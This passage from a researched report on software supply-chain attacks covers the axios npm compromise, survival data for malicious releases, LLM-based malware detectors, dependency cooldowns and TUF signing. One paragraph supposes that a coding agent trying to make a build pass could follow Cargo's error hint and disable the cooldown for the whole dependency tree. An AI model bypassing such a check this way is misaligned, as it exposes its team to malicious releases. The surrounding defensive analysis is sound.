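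A malicious release can also remain on mirrors after the registry removes it. Mirrors are copies of a registry, run by many companies and universities, and they can be out of date. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) found many malicious packages still on PyPI mirrors around the world. A team that installs from a mirror therefore needs to know how quickly the mirror deletes packages that the registry has removed.

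### How the axios attack unfolded

Axios is a JavaScript library for sending web requests. According to Datadog, it is downloaded over 100 million times a week, and 174,000 other npm packages depend on it. After a supply-chain attack on Axios, its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, published a detailed account, which Solar Designer (2026) reproduced in *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, a message to a security mailing list.

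About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted Saayman. The attackers invited him to a Slack workspace with the company's branding, links to its LinkedIn posts and apparently fake profiles of its staff. They then arranged a Microsoft Teams video meeting, during which he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed what he took to be a missing part of Teams, but it was a remote access trojan, a program that lets an outsider control the computer, and it gave the attackers his npm credentials.

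At 05:57 UTC on March 30, the attackers published plain-crypto-js, a lookalike of the package crypto-js. At 00:21 the next day, they published axios 1.14.1, which listed a newer version of plain-crypto-js as a dependency. According to VentureBeat, they did not change the axios source code. They published from the command line, bypassing the project's usual automated release workflow.

Anyone who installed axios 1.14.1 also got plain-crypto-js, which downloaded and ran a trojan during installation, according to Datadog's analysis (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026). Any project with a caret range such as `^1.14.0` would accept the release as a routine patch. About 39 minutes after releasing 1.14.1, the attackers published 0.30.4, with the same payload, for projects still on the older 0.30 line. The security company Huntress detected the first infection 89 seconds after the malicious package went live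 and confirmed at least 135 infected systems among its customers.

Outsiders detected the attack around 01:00, and users began to post warnings on the project's issue page. The attackers used Saayman's account to delete the warnings. At 01:38 another axios contributor publicly proposed marking the two versions as unsafe, pointed out the deletions and contacted npm. npm removed both releases at 03:15 and plain-crypto-js at 03:29.

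More than three quarters of the exposure therefore came after somebody had detected the attack. For part of that time, a careful developer or agent who checked the project's issue page before updating could have found no warning, because the attackers controlled the page. Waiting a day to update would have avoided the attack without requiring anyone to judge the release. Reading the changed axios code would have revealed little beyond one new dependency, although an unfamiliar dependency in a patch release is a good reason to stop.

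### Estimating how many malicious releases survive a wait

Researchers can combine these lifetimes into a survival curve. In medicine, such a curve shows the share of patients still alive after a given time. Here *S(d)* is the share of malicious releases that nobody has detected *d* days after publication. If *q* is the share of new releases that are malicious, then a team that installs releases at an age of *d* days, and avoids those already exposed, has roughly this risk:

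chance that an installed release is malicious = *q* × *S(d)*

Santos-Grueiro approximates the curve in two ways. The first counts how many of the 41 reconstructed releases were still available. The second measures the time until an advisory appeared, using every npm malware advisory in GitHub's database from April 2023 to September 2026 for packages that already had at least three apparently harmless versions. It covers 4,229 malicious versions of 1,654 packages.

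| Age of the release | Still available, 41 reconstructed releases | No advisory yet, 4,229 versions on npm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12% | 24% |
| 7 days | 2% | 17% |
| 30 days | 2% | 10% |
| 365 days | 2% | Under 1% |

The 2% that remains in the middle column is the one release with no known removal time.

The first day of waiting is by far the most valuable, whichever column a team uses. In the larger dataset, the share of malicious releases still available falls by 76 percentage points on the first day, by another seven over the next six days, and by seven more over the 23 days after that.

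Tassio (2026), a doctoral student at the University of Kansas, used the same GitHub database to estimate how old a release should be before it is safe to install. He combined detection times with npm download counts and, in a talk at an Open Source Security Foundation event in October, recommended waiting eight days. His stated aim is confidence that updated releases contain no malicious code. Eight days seems too short for that across npm as a whole, since about one malicious version in six still had no advisory after seven days (right-hand column). The recommendation may fit popular packages better.

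The larger dataset also allows a crude guess at how often established packages receive malicious releases. npm hosts about 3.57 million packages, and 1,654 of them received one over three and a half years, or about 1 in 7,500 per year. At that rate, a project with 500 dependencies would have roughly a 1 in 15 chance each year that at least one of them receives a malicious release. If the team installed every release one day after it was published, its chance of installing a malicious one would be about 1 in 60 each year.

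These numbers could be several times too low or too high. Many npm packages are abandoned or have only one or two versions, so they inflate the total but are unlikely to be dependencies. Attackers also prefer popular packages. The 1,654 packages come from only 33 separate incidents, because a single worm can hit hundreds at once. A project is therefore more likely to have several affected dependencies in one week and none for years. The clustering also makes the survival curve less certain than it would be with 4,229 independent versions, since one unusually fast or slow response can shift the whole curve.

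#### Undetected malware

Advisories often appear after the registry has removed the malware, so the right-hand column overstates how long some releases were available. A more serious problem is that the data includes only releases that somebody detected, so it understates how long malicious releases stay available overall.

Datasets on how long malicious releases stay available leave out the ones nobody has detected, because researchers don't know which of the releases still online are malicious. Until November 2024, the credential stealer on PyPI would have been missing from every such dataset, even though it had been available since 2021.

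If a share *u* of malicious releases is never detected, the true curve is:

*S(d)* = *u* + (1 − *u*) × observed *S(d)*

If one malicious release in ten is never detected, the surviving share after seven days is 25% instead of 17%. No waiting period, even a year, can bring that share below *u*, which is 10% in this example.

Nobody knows the value of *u*, but it is not zero. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new detector found 219 previously unidentified malicious packages on PyPI, which PyPI staff confirmed. The share is probably lower for hijacked releases of popular packages, which many companies scan and many users run, but nobody has measured it directly.

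#### Lists of famous attacks

Much of the public argument for waiting before installing new releases relies on short lists of well-known incidents. In November 2025 William Woodruff examined ten supply chain attacks. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that eight of them had attack windows of less than a week. Woodruff calculated that waiting 14 days would have stopped all but one. GitHub cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to 2026 and says a waiting period could have filtered out most of the short-lived ones, but it doesn't give a count.

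Woodruff's ten attacks were not a random sample, and even if they had been, eight out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Attacks become famous when they hit popular packages, which have many users who might notice something wrong. A quiet attack on an obscure library is less likely to make the list, even if it lasts for months. But unusually long attacks, such as the xz backdoor, which went undetected for about five weeks, may also be more likely to become famous.

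The lists also overlap heavily. For example, Woodruff, Dreizler and Santos-Grueiro all include Nx and chalk, and GitHub's post uses chalk and axios. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four independent samples would be. It provides good evidence that registries remove noticed attacks on popular packages within days, but little evidence about attacks that nobody noticed.

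insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, objects that these attacks took place while most targets updated quickly, and that attackers could change their methods if everyone waited. How far this would shift the curve depends on who detects malware. A scanner can examine a release that nobody has installed, but a user can't notice strange behavior in a program that isn't running.

### Who catches malicious releases

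npm does not require a malware scan before publication, so detection usually begins when a release is already public. Security companies and independent researchers scan new releases, and ordinary users report suspicious ones. In the LiteLLM attack, the first report reached PyPI after 1 hour 19 minutes, and PyPI quarantined the releases 1 hour 12 minutes later. Thirteen concerned users had sent reports.

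PyPI quarantined telnyx automatically, using a system that gives extra weight to reports from trusted researchers. The first report came 1 hour 45 minutes after the release, and quarantine followed 1 hour 57 minutes after that, a slower response than for LiteLLM. Automation at the registry therefore won't necessarily reduce exposure to minutes, though one case can't show whether automatic quarantine is slower in general.

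#### How accurate the scanners are

In the most thorough comparison so far, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, tested 11 detection tools in 16 versions on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 popular, apparently harmless package versions. These six results show the range:

| Detector | How it judges a package | Malware caught | Alerts that were correct |
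|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, static version | Flags any use of sensitive functions | 98.7% | 50.4% |
| GuardDog | Matches suspicious patterns and traces data sent to the network | 89.9% | 97.0% |
| GENIE | Requires strict evidence of data theft | 46.1% | 99.8% |
| SAP, decision tree | Compares statistics with those of known malware | 65.6% | 99.9% |
| SocketAI | Asks a language model to judge the code and then challenge its own judgment | 44.4% | 98.2% |
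| IntelGuard | Gives a language model similar examples of known malware | 93.8% | 98.2% |

The differences arise largely because malicious and harmless packages use the same functions. A build tool and a trojan may both run shell commands, and a web client and a credential stealer both send data over the network. A detector that flags every such function catches nearly all malware but produces thousands of false alarms. If it flags only packages with proof of bad intent, it misses a lot of malware.

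SocketAI and IntelGuard used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, but IntelGuard caught more than twice as much malware. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to the examples that IntelGuard retrieves and to SocketAI's instruction to doubt its first judgment, which often led the model to withdraw a correct alert. IntelGuard's examples come from more than 8,000 published threat reports, and if some of those reports cover the malware in the test, its score is too high. The model is also small and old by late 2026 standards, so the comparison is better evidence of how to design a detector than of what current models can do.

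Detectors can perform much worse on malware newer than their training data. The decision-tree version of SAP scored 87.15% on malware from 2021 but only 39.49% on malware from 2023, which was simpler and looked more like ordinary code.

#### Why false alarms matter so much

Nearly half of the packages in that test were malicious, but hardly any are on a real registry. *MalGuard* (2025) describes running a detector on every package uploaded to PyPI between December 21, 2024 and January 28, 2025. The detector flagged 144 of the 64,348 packages, and reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious, about 1 in 570 of all those uploaded. Most of the false alarms were users' test packages, and six were pranks.

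At that rate, 100,000 new packages would include about 176 malicious ones. IntelGuard would catch about 165 of them, but it wrongly flagged 1.5% of the harmless packages in the test, so it would also raise nearly 1,500 false alarms. Nine out of ten alerts would be wrong. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since popular packages cause more false alarms than typical ones, but it shows why a 98% score on a balanced test isn't enough to justify a registry deleting packages automatically.

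Toda and Mori's CHASE, a team of language-model agents that decode hidden code and look up suspicious web addresses, did much better in testing. It caught 98.4% of 500 malicious packages and wrongly flagged 0.08% of 2,500 harmless ones. At those rates, it would raise about 80 false alarms and 173 correct ones on the same 100,000 packages. But the false-alarm rate is based on only two mistakes, so it could easily be several times higher in use. CHASE also examines only the files that run when someone installs or first loads a package.

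Registries and companies can tolerate different numbers of false alarms. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a 37-day trial on PyPI in which a detector with strict settings examined 91,949 packages. It found about 2.5 malicious packages a day, with two false alarms. For a large software company that used 1,596 packages, the researchers accepted a false-alarm rate of 10%, which produced only 1.24 false alarms a day because the company had far fewer releases to check. A team can therefore block flagged updates until a person reviews them, even if the detector would raise too many false alarms for a whole registry.

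A clean scan is weaker evidence. GuardDog caught only 27% of the malware that tampers with web pages, and IntelGuard caught 62.5%. The malicious code in chalk and debug was of this type, and people still caught it within about two hours. Also, 80.3% of the malware in the npm comparison made no attempt to evade detection, but attackers could start trying to if more registries and teams blocked releases based on scans.

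Lifetimes may also grow because of npm's defenses. About 82% of the malicious versions in the comparison declared a script that runs on installation. Now that npm blocks such scripts by default, attackers have a reason to put malicious code in the program itself. Datadog warns that code which doesn't run on installation takes longer to discover, and that patient attackers may delay running it until a waiting period has passed. Nearly all the exposure times measured so far predate npm's block on install scripts.

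## How long to wait before installing a new release

Waiting lowers compromise risk but raises late-patch risk, so the best wait depends on how quickly each one changes. One formula covers both. If a team installs a release *d* days after its publication, the expected loss is

*L(d)* = *q* × *S(d)* × *M* + *v* × *A(d)* × *V*

The first three quantities make up compromise risk and the last three make up late-patch risk:

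- *q*, the chance that the release is malicious
- *S(d)*, the share of malicious releases that nobody has detected by day *d*
- *M*, the harm if the team installs a malicious release
- *v*, the chance that the release fixes a hole that matters to this team
- *A(d)*, the chance that somebody attacks the team through that hole within *d* days
- *V*, the harm from such an attack

Another day of waiting is worthwhile as long as it removes more compromise risk than it adds late-patch risk:

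*q* × *M* × [*S(d)* − *S(d + 1)*] > *v* × *V* × [*A(d + 1)* − *A(d)*]

*S* drops steeply on the first day and then levels off, so the left side soon becomes small. If the chance of an attack is the same every day, the right side stays constant, and the team should install on the first day for which the inequality fails. If it fails for *d* = 0, the team should install at once. When most attacks come in the first hours, the team has to compare the totals *L(d)* instead, because the right side can be small on a later day just because most of the attacks have already happened.

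### A worked example

Suppose both kinds of incident do equal harm, so *M* = *V* = 1. One release in 10,000 is malicious, and one routine release in 100 fixes a security hole that matters to the team. 30% of malicious releases are still undetected after one day, 20% after three days and 10% after seven days. (These round numbers roughly fit the survival data above but are a little pessimistic for the first day.) The chance that somebody attacks the team through an open hole is 0.1% a day.

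Installing at once costs 0.00010, all of it compromise risk. Waiting three days costs 0.00002 for malicious releases plus 0.00003 for attacks, or 0.00005 in total. Waiting seven days costs 0.00008, because the extra attacks outweigh the extra malware that other people have caught. The table gives the same results as expected incidents per 100,000 updates, and adds three variations:

| Release | At once | 1 day | 3 days | 7 days |
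|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine release | 10 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Routine release of a build tool that outsiders can't reach (*v* = 1 in 1,000) | 10 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Routine release, attacks ten times as likely | 10 | 13 | 32 | 71 |
| Known fix for a hole in the team's service (*v* = 1) | 10 | 103 | 302 | 701 |

For a routine release, waiting one day is slightly better than waiting three, but the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs. A longer wait is better for a build tool, because a vulnerability in it is rarely useful to an outside attacker and because it tends to run on machines that hold credentials, which raises *M*.

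Waiting three days to install a known fix results in a loss of about 0.003, thirty times the loss from installing it at once. Waiting would be better only if more than about 1 in 270 such fixes (0.4%) were malicious. If attacks were ten times as likely, at 1% a day, even a one-day wait would be worse than installing routine releases at once.

The npm data in the previous section suggest that about 1 in 7,500 packages receives malicious releases in a year, with an average of 2.6 malicious versions each. If a typical package publishes ten releases a year, about 1 release in 29,000 is malicious. That is close to the threshold of 1 in 27,000, below which a three-day wait is no longer worthwhile for a routine release, though a one-day wait would still help. But attackers prefer popular packages, so *q* is probably higher for the packages most teams use.

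An attack rate of 0.1% a day is probably too high for an average flaw. By VulnCheck's figures, attackers are already using about a third of one percent of CVEs on the day of publication. If they reached every vulnerable team within three days, each team's risk would be about 0.1% a day, but in practice they reach far fewer teams, so the risk is lower. For the PHP flaws on a public website, 0.1% is far too low. *A(3)* was close to 1, and no plausible value of *q* could have justified waiting.

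The formula also leaves out faulty releases, which are much more common than malicious ones. Waiting gives other users time to find the bugs, which was the original purpose of waiting periods. Renovate, another widely used update bot, introduced a waiting period in 2019 because npm lets maintainers withdraw a release within 72 hours, and a withdrawal can break the build of a project that has already adopted the release.

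### How a cooldown works

A cooldown is a minimum age that a release must reach before a tool may install or propose it. To apply it, a package manager looks up the publication time of each version that the manifest allows, discards the versions that are too young, and installs the newest one left.

ekse (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns in rust*, demonstrates this with Cargo, the package manager for the Rust language, which gets cooldowns in version 1.100. With the minimum age set to 25 days, ekse asked Cargo to add a package named console. Cargo passed over version 0.16.6, which was 24 days old, and chose 0.16.4. It also passed over a 28-hour-old release of libc, which the project needed only as a transitive dependency.

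When ekse specifically requested console 0.16.6, Cargo returned an error that included a setting to turn off the check. ekse wanted an exception only for console, but the setting applied to the whole dependency tree, so Cargo also installed the new libc, which was then 30 hours old. The suggestion in the error message is convenient for a developer in a hurry, but a coding agent trying to make a build pass can follow it too.

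Cargo then recorded the new versions in the lockfile, and later installations accepted them. Ruby's package manager, Bundler, also exempts versions that are already in the lockfile. The exemption keeps existing projects from breaking, but it also lets anyone who can edit the lockfile get a release past the check before it is old enough.

Cooldowns spread quickly in 2026. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026), a review of sixteen weeks of package-manager news, found that more tools had added cooldowns than any other feature. The JavaScript package managers npm, pnpm and Yarn all have them, as do the main installers for Python. Go and PHP's Composer do not, and Nesbitt found no sign that anyone had discussed adding them to Maven or Gradle, the main Java tools. Teams using any of these four tools have to rely on an update bot to delay installation.

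Update bots apply the waiting period to the updates they propose. Dependabot doesn't open a pull request until the release is old enough, while Renovate can prepare the change early and mark it as pending. Neither bot delays an installation command that a developer or an agent runs directly. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, gives the example of someone who typed `pip install litellm` outside a configured project during the LiteLLM attack. A waiting period set in the project file would not have protected that person.

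Default waits vary from two hours to three weeks:

| Tool | Default wait | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code, a code editor | 2 hours | Automatic extension updates, except from publishers such as Microsoft and OpenAI |
| Dependabot | 3 days | Version updates, but not security updates |
| Renovate, with its "best practices" settings | 3 days | npm packages |
| Snyk, a security scanner | 21 days, not adjustable | Automatic upgrade pull requests |

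GitHub announced Dependabot's default three-day wait on July 14, 2026, in a notice that Willison (2026) quotes. The wait applies without any configuration, and projects can lengthen it, shorten it or opt out. GitHub says three days is long enough to outlast most attacks on popular packages without delaying updates more than necessary. It doesn't publish a calculation, but the worked example suggests that three days is a sensible default for routine releases.

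#### Cooldowns that silently do nothing

In May 2026, the build tool Nx, which attackers had already hijacked once, had a seven-day cooldown in its configuration. A contributor still installed a malicious dependency 77 minutes after it was published, because the project's version of pnpm was too old to support the setting and ignored it. *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that the credentials stolen in that attack contributed to a malicious release of Nx's editor extension a week later.

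Version 12 of both npm and pnpm stops with an error when it finds a setting it doesn't recognize. This catches spelling mistakes, but it doesn't help teams on older versions. Bugs in update bots can also let new releases through too early. *This week in package management* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that Renovate's maintainers disclosed a way around its minimum release age in August 2026, along with nine other security flaws. A team can test its setup by requesting a package released that day through each tool and checking that the tool blocks it.

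Dependabot can measure the wrong age for GitHub Actions, which are reusable steps for build workflows, because it uses the date of the underlying commit instead of the release date. An action committed 100 days ago passes a seven-day check even if its maintainer released it yesterday. Git also lets committers set a commit's date, so an attacker could backdate one.

An attacker could also add a malicious file to an old release that people already trust. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026). No confirmed attack on PyPI had used this method, but such an attack would have defeated any tool that checked the release's age instead of each file's age.

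### Letting security fixes through

Because delaying a known security fix is so risky, most tools exempt such fixes from the wait. Dependabot proposes security updates immediately. It also sets the minimum age to zero for those updates in pnpm and Yarn, because the project's own cooldown would otherwise block the fix. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait for a package if the version in the lockfile has a published security advisory.

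An exemption from the minimum age should cover as little as possible. If the tool drops the minimum age for a whole command, a fix that needs a newer version of another package could cause that version to be installed too, however new it is, as libc came in with console.

The exemption depends on an advisory, but as the Java data showed, many fixes are silent and most are released before their CVE is published. AI may be making silent fixes more common. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Greg KH, 2026) quotes the developer Willy Tarreau, who predicts the end of embargoes, the agreements to keep a flaw secret until a set date. Tarreau now removes unneeded details from change descriptions and just publishes the release. Another participant, Yves-Alexis Perez, objects that this also hides security fixes from the people who need to pass them on to users.

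A three-day cooldown delays a silent fix by at most three days, or less if an advisory appears sooner and the tool lifts the wait. Many projects take months to update anyway. But waits can add up along a chain of packages. Suppose ms releases a fix, and debug and Express each have to publish a new version before the example service can use it. If both projects and the service's own team wait three days, the fix arrives after nine days. Version ranges usually prevent this by allowing the new ms directly, and the team can use an override if they don't.

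#### Forged urgency

An attacker who controls a maintainer's account could publish an advisory against the current version and name a malicious release as the fix. Bots that trusted the advisory would propose the malicious release without waiting, and developers would have a reason to install it quickly.

Readers debated which releases should skip the wait in the comments on *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026). One suggested that only releases with a CVE should, and another replied that "everybody can issue CVEs". The first reader answered that a CVE draws attention, which an attacker would rather avoid. This is reasonable because security researchers study new advisories closely, but the attention may not deter an attacker who needs only an hour or two.

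In the worked example, installing known fixes immediately is the better policy as long as fewer than about 1 in 270 are malicious. Forged fixes would have to become fairly common to reach that rate. Even then, installing immediately would be better for a flaw like the ones in PHP, though the team should still check that the fix is genuine.

A team can reduce the risk of rushing in a malicious release disguised as an urgent fix by waiving the waiting period only when someone other than the package's publisher has confirmed the security advisory. A bot can apply that rule mechanically. An agent that judges urgency from release notes is easier to fool, because an attacker who publishes a malicious release also writes its notes.

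### What teams choose

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined how projects used the feature before it became the default. The study covered the 1,462 of the 10,000 most-starred GitHub repositories that were active and had a valid Dependabot configuration. Between July 2025 and April 2026, 135 of these (9%) set a cooldown, and none had stopped using it entirely by the end.

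A repository can set a separate wait for each ecosystem it uses, such as npm or Docker. Of 244 settings with a general wait, 157 (64%) were for seven days, and the rest ranged from two to 42 days.

Seven days is popular partly because zizmor, a program that checks build workflows for security problems, warns by default about shorter cooldowns. Warnings from zizmor or similar programs prompted 43 of the 92 adoptions for which the researchers could find a reason. All six projects that later lengthened their cooldowns went from three or four days to seven. Many of these teams were probably clearing a warning rather than weighing the two risks. Tanaka and colleagues stress that their data don't show that any particular wait is best.

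Fewer than 10% of the settings had separate waits for major, minor and patch releases. Among those that did, the median wait was 21 days for major releases and three for patches. Waiting longer for major releases makes sense as a way to avoid incompatible changes, but little sense as a defense against malware, because the attacker chooses the version number.

One project came closer to what the formula suggests by setting shorter waits for packages it used in production and in tests than for its other development tools.

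These were popular projects, and the adopters were more active than the rest, with a median of 54 Dependabot pull requests in the ten months, compared with 19 for the others. Less active projects may choose differently. The figures also predate the new default, which applies a three-day wait even for teams that don't know about cooldowns.

A cooldown matters most where nobody reviews updates. Tanaka and colleagues cite earlier research in which outside automation merged about 8% of Dependabot's pull requests. In those projects, the cooldown may be the only delay before an attacker's upload reaches the main code.

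A company can apply a wait to everyone at once. Jurković (2026), in *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, describes a server that sits between a company and the public registries and withholds npm and PyPI releases until they are seven days old. In its first twelve days it refused 71 downloads. Jurković looked at some of them and found only normal releases of common tools. This result is likely even if the policy is good. If 1 release in 10,000 is malicious, the chance that any of the 71 refused downloads was malicious is under 1%, so a team can't judge a wait by counting the attacks it blocks in a few weeks.

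### Free-riding on early adopters

Paterson objects that a cooldown protects one team only because another team installs the release first and gets hacked. He calls the people who install early "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers" and argues that a practice that depends on them can't be a sound rule for everyone. He proposes an upload queue instead, in which registries hold every release for a few days before anyone can download it.

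William Woodruff, whose review of ten attacks helped popularize cooldowns, agrees that upload queues would be better but thinks it is hard to take instant publication away now that developers expect it. He disputes that teams who wait are free-riding on other developers. In a reply that Brockmeier quotes, he says these teams rely on security companies, which have a financial incentive to find malware as quickly as possible. A participant in quad's forum thread, *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, makes the same point and adds that a successful detection is good marketing.

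Some companies scan new releases before anyone has installed them. But Huntress detected the axios attack on an infected machine, and thirteen users reported the malicious LiteLLM releases to PyPI. If every user had waited to install these releases, some of those warnings would have come later.

If everyone waited to install new releases, detection of malicious ones would have to become much slower before waiting was worse than installing immediately. In the worked example, a three-day wait is better unless more than 70% of malicious releases remain undetected after three days, and the example assumes that 20% do.

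Woodruff also argued in 2025 that it was unrealistic to expect everyone to wait, because some people will always want the newest version. This is less reassuring now that Dependabot waits three days by default, since it accounts for more than 65% of dependency-bot activity on GitHub, according to research that Tanaka and colleagues cite. Many people still install by hand, so there are still early adopters. Comparing detection times before and after July 2026 would show whether having fewer of them slows detection.

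The moral objection to waiting, that early installers take the risk for everyone else, is weaker if they do so knowingly. It is stronger for beginners who have never seen the delay setting, and defaults help them most. A phased rollout, in which a release reaches a growing share of users, would spread the risk more evenly, but the first group would still be taking it for the rest.

### Malware that outlasts the wait

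Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that a release doesn't become trustworthy by getting older. Some malware does nothing suspicious until it reaches a particular target, and attackers can program it to stay inactive until a typical cooldown has passed. Sonatype sells a product that inspects new releases, so it has an interest in this argument, but GitHub concedes that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers and compromised build systems.

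Suppose half of all attackers made their malware lie dormant and nobody detected any of it within three days. The share of malicious releases surviving the wait would rise from 20% to 60%. The expected loss in the routine example would rise from 5 to 9 incidents per 100,000 updates, only slightly below the 10 expected from installing at once.

Dormancy also carries a risk for the attacker, because scanners read code whether or not it runs, and every extra day gives them another chance to recognize it. Paterson points out that in most of these attacks the whole release was unauthorized, not just the malicious code in it. A maintainer who sees a release that nobody on the project published has reason to raise the alarm, even if the release does nothing malicious yet. The axios attackers had to delete warnings to keep their releases available for three hours, and doing so for a week would be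 much harder.

This doesn't apply to an attacker who has become a trusted maintainer, as in the xz case. Nobody is surprised when a maintainer publishes a release, and a seven-day wait would have ended about a month before anyone discovered the backdoor.

### The case for installing faster

Some security writers think delay is now the greater danger. Schneier (2026) agrees with Microsoft that the time available for patching has shrunk to "immediately", because AI can work out an attack from a patch as soon as the patch is public.

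*Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes a flaw in cohttp, a web library for the OCaml language, that could let outsiders read files they shouldn't. Minutes after Madhavapeddy opened a public pull request to fix it in August, his own web server received probes that matched the bug. He also found that his AI agents could work out the exploit from a rough idea of the flaw.

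The probes are weaker evidence than the experiment with the agents. Automated programs constantly test web servers for this general type of flaw, so the timing on one server could be a coincidence. But if an agent can work from a vague description, attackers may begin before there is a release to install, and each day of cooldown then adds to a delay the team couldn't avoid.

These arguments support installing known fixes at once, which the usual exemption already allows. They count against cooldowns for routine releases only if attackers also find and exploit silent fixes quickly. In the worked example, this corresponds to the daily chance of an attack rising from 0.1% to 1%. A team with an exposed web framework could reasonably install the framework's routine releases after a day, or immediately, and still wait a week to update its build tools.

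Brockmeier's readers disagreed about how many teams face such a high risk. One argued that web frameworks and consumer apps need security updates immediately, and that most users can't tell which updates matter to them. Another replied that if attackers can probe only 1% of sites a day, an ordinary site has days before an attack becomes more likely than not. But a team should wait only as long as waiting is safer than installing, not until an attack is likely. At 1% a day, delaying a known fix by a week carries about a 7% risk of attack, far more than the chance that the fix is malicious.

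Exempting security fixes from the cooldown does little unless a team can already deploy fixes quickly. If a team needs two weeks to test and deploy any change, letting urgent fixes skip a three-day cooldown still leaves it exposed for two weeks. Locati (2026) similarly argues that organizations will get little from AI tools that find vulnerabilities unless they can already put fixes into production quickly.

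## Checking where a release came from

A team that installs an urgent fix on the day it appears can't wait for others to find out whether it is malicious, but it can still check that the fix came from the right place. A program can compare the file with its published hash and look up who signed it and which source code it came from, without a person or a language model reading anything. These checks stop some attacks completely, but in 2026 attackers published malicious versions of dozens of npm packages that passed npm's own checks on where a release comes from.

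### What a hash or a signature leaves open

A digital signature shows whether a file has changed, as the hash in a lockfile does, and also shows who approved it. The maintainers sign each release with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file.

Suppose the maintainers of ms, the small time converter in the Express example, sign every release. An attacker who runs a mirror of the registry can't alter a release without breaking its signature. Signatures alone still leave room for several attacks:

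- In a rollback attack, the mirror serves an old release with a known hole. The signature is valid, because the maintainers really did sign that release.
- In a freeze attack, the mirror keeps presenting the same release as the newest one after the maintainers have published a fix.
- In a mix-and-match attack, the mirror combines releases that were never current at the same time, such as a new debug with an old ms.
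- An attacker who steals the private key can sign anything, and users have no reliable way to learn that they should stop trusting it.

Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, and their work led to The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for secure update systems.

### How TUF divides up trust

A system that follows TUF publishes signed metadata, which are short files stating which releases are genuine and current. Four roles sign these files, each with its own keys:

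| Role | What its file contains | Where the private keys belong |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys that clients should trust for each role | Offline |
| Targets | The name, size and hash of each genuine file | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Offline |
| Timestamp | The hash and version number of the current snapshot file | On the server, which signs automatically |

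An offline key is one that the registry keeps off its servers, for example in a special hardware device, so an attacker who breaks into a server can't copy it.

Every metadata file has a version number and an expiry date. The client (the program that installs updates) uses the version number to detect a rollback, and rejects any file older than one it has already accepted. The expiry date limits a freeze, because an attacker without the keys can resend an old file only until it expires. The snapshot file prevents mixing by listing which versions belong together.

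TUF limits the damage from stolen keys by letting each role require several signatures. A registry might give five people a root key each and require signatures from any three of them, so a thief with two keys could not change anything. The client counts only one signature per key.

The targets role can also delegate the signing of some files to other keys. A registry could require two of Express's three maintainers to sign each release. A thief who obtained two of their keys could then poison Express but no other package. The registry can cancel a delegation by signing a new targets file without it.

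When a client looks for updates, it checks the files in a fixed order:

1. It starts from a root file that came with the client and downloads any newer root files one by one. It accepts each only if enough keys from both the old file and the new one signed it, and then checks that the latest has not expired.
2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signatures, the version number and the expiry date. If the version is the same as last time, there is nothing new and the client stops.
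3. It downloads the snapshot file, compares it with the hash and version in the timestamp file, and checks the signatures and expiry date. It also checks that no targets file has gone back to an earlier version or disappeared from the list.
4. It downloads the targets file, makes the same kinds of checks, and follows any delegations until it finds the release it wants.
5. It downloads the release itself, stops if the file is larger than the metadata allow, and compares the hash. Only then does the installer get the file.

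The first step lets the registry replace its keys without losing its users. If the old root file requires two signatures and the new one requires three, the new file needs signatures from two of the old keys and three of the new. A machine that has been off for years can catch up by checking each new root file in order. Somebody still has to obtain the first root file safely, because there is no earlier file to check it against.

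### What a thief can do with a registry's server

Suppose a registry uses TUF and has delegated ms to its maintainers, who keep their keys offline. The registry publishes releases all day, so it keeps the timestamp and snapshot keys on its server, although the specification recommends keeping the snapshot key offline. Attackers take over the server and copy both keys. The example team's build server updated yesterday and stored version 14 of the metadata for ms.

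The attackers still can't get the build server to install a poisoned ms. The poisoned file's hash would have to appear in metadata signed with the maintainers' keys, which the attackers don't have. They can't name themselves as maintainers either, because that requires the offline targets keys. They can't return the build server to version 13, even with a freshly signed snapshot, because the server has a record of version 14.

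If the maintainers repair a security hole and publish version 15, the attackers can hide the fix by continuing to sign new timestamps and snapshots that list version 14. The build server won't notice until some file that the attackers can't re-sign expires. If the maintainers set version 14 to expire after 90 days, the attackers could hide the fix for up to 90 days. A shorter expiry period reduces this risk, but the maintainers then have to use their offline keys more often.

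The attackers could also list version 1,000,000 for ms, so that the real version 15 would later look like a rollback. Under TUF, the people who hold the root keys can recover by regaining the server and then signing a new root file with new timestamp and snapshot keys. Clients that accept the new root file delete their stored timestamp and snapshot files, which removes the false version number.

All this depends on the client keeping the metadata it received before. Many build servers and coding agents start each job on a clean machine. That machine has no record of version 14, so the attackers could give it version 13 or any earlier version that had not expired. A team that wants protection from rollbacks has to keep the metadata between jobs or rely on a lockfile.

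#### New packages and online keys

New packages are harder to protect because the registry has to sign for them as soon as they arrive. PyPI received about 1,650 packages a day during the trial of the MalGuard detector, too many for anyone to sign for with a key kept offline. The registry therefore needs a key on its server for automatic signing, and an attacker who steals that key can use it to sign malware.

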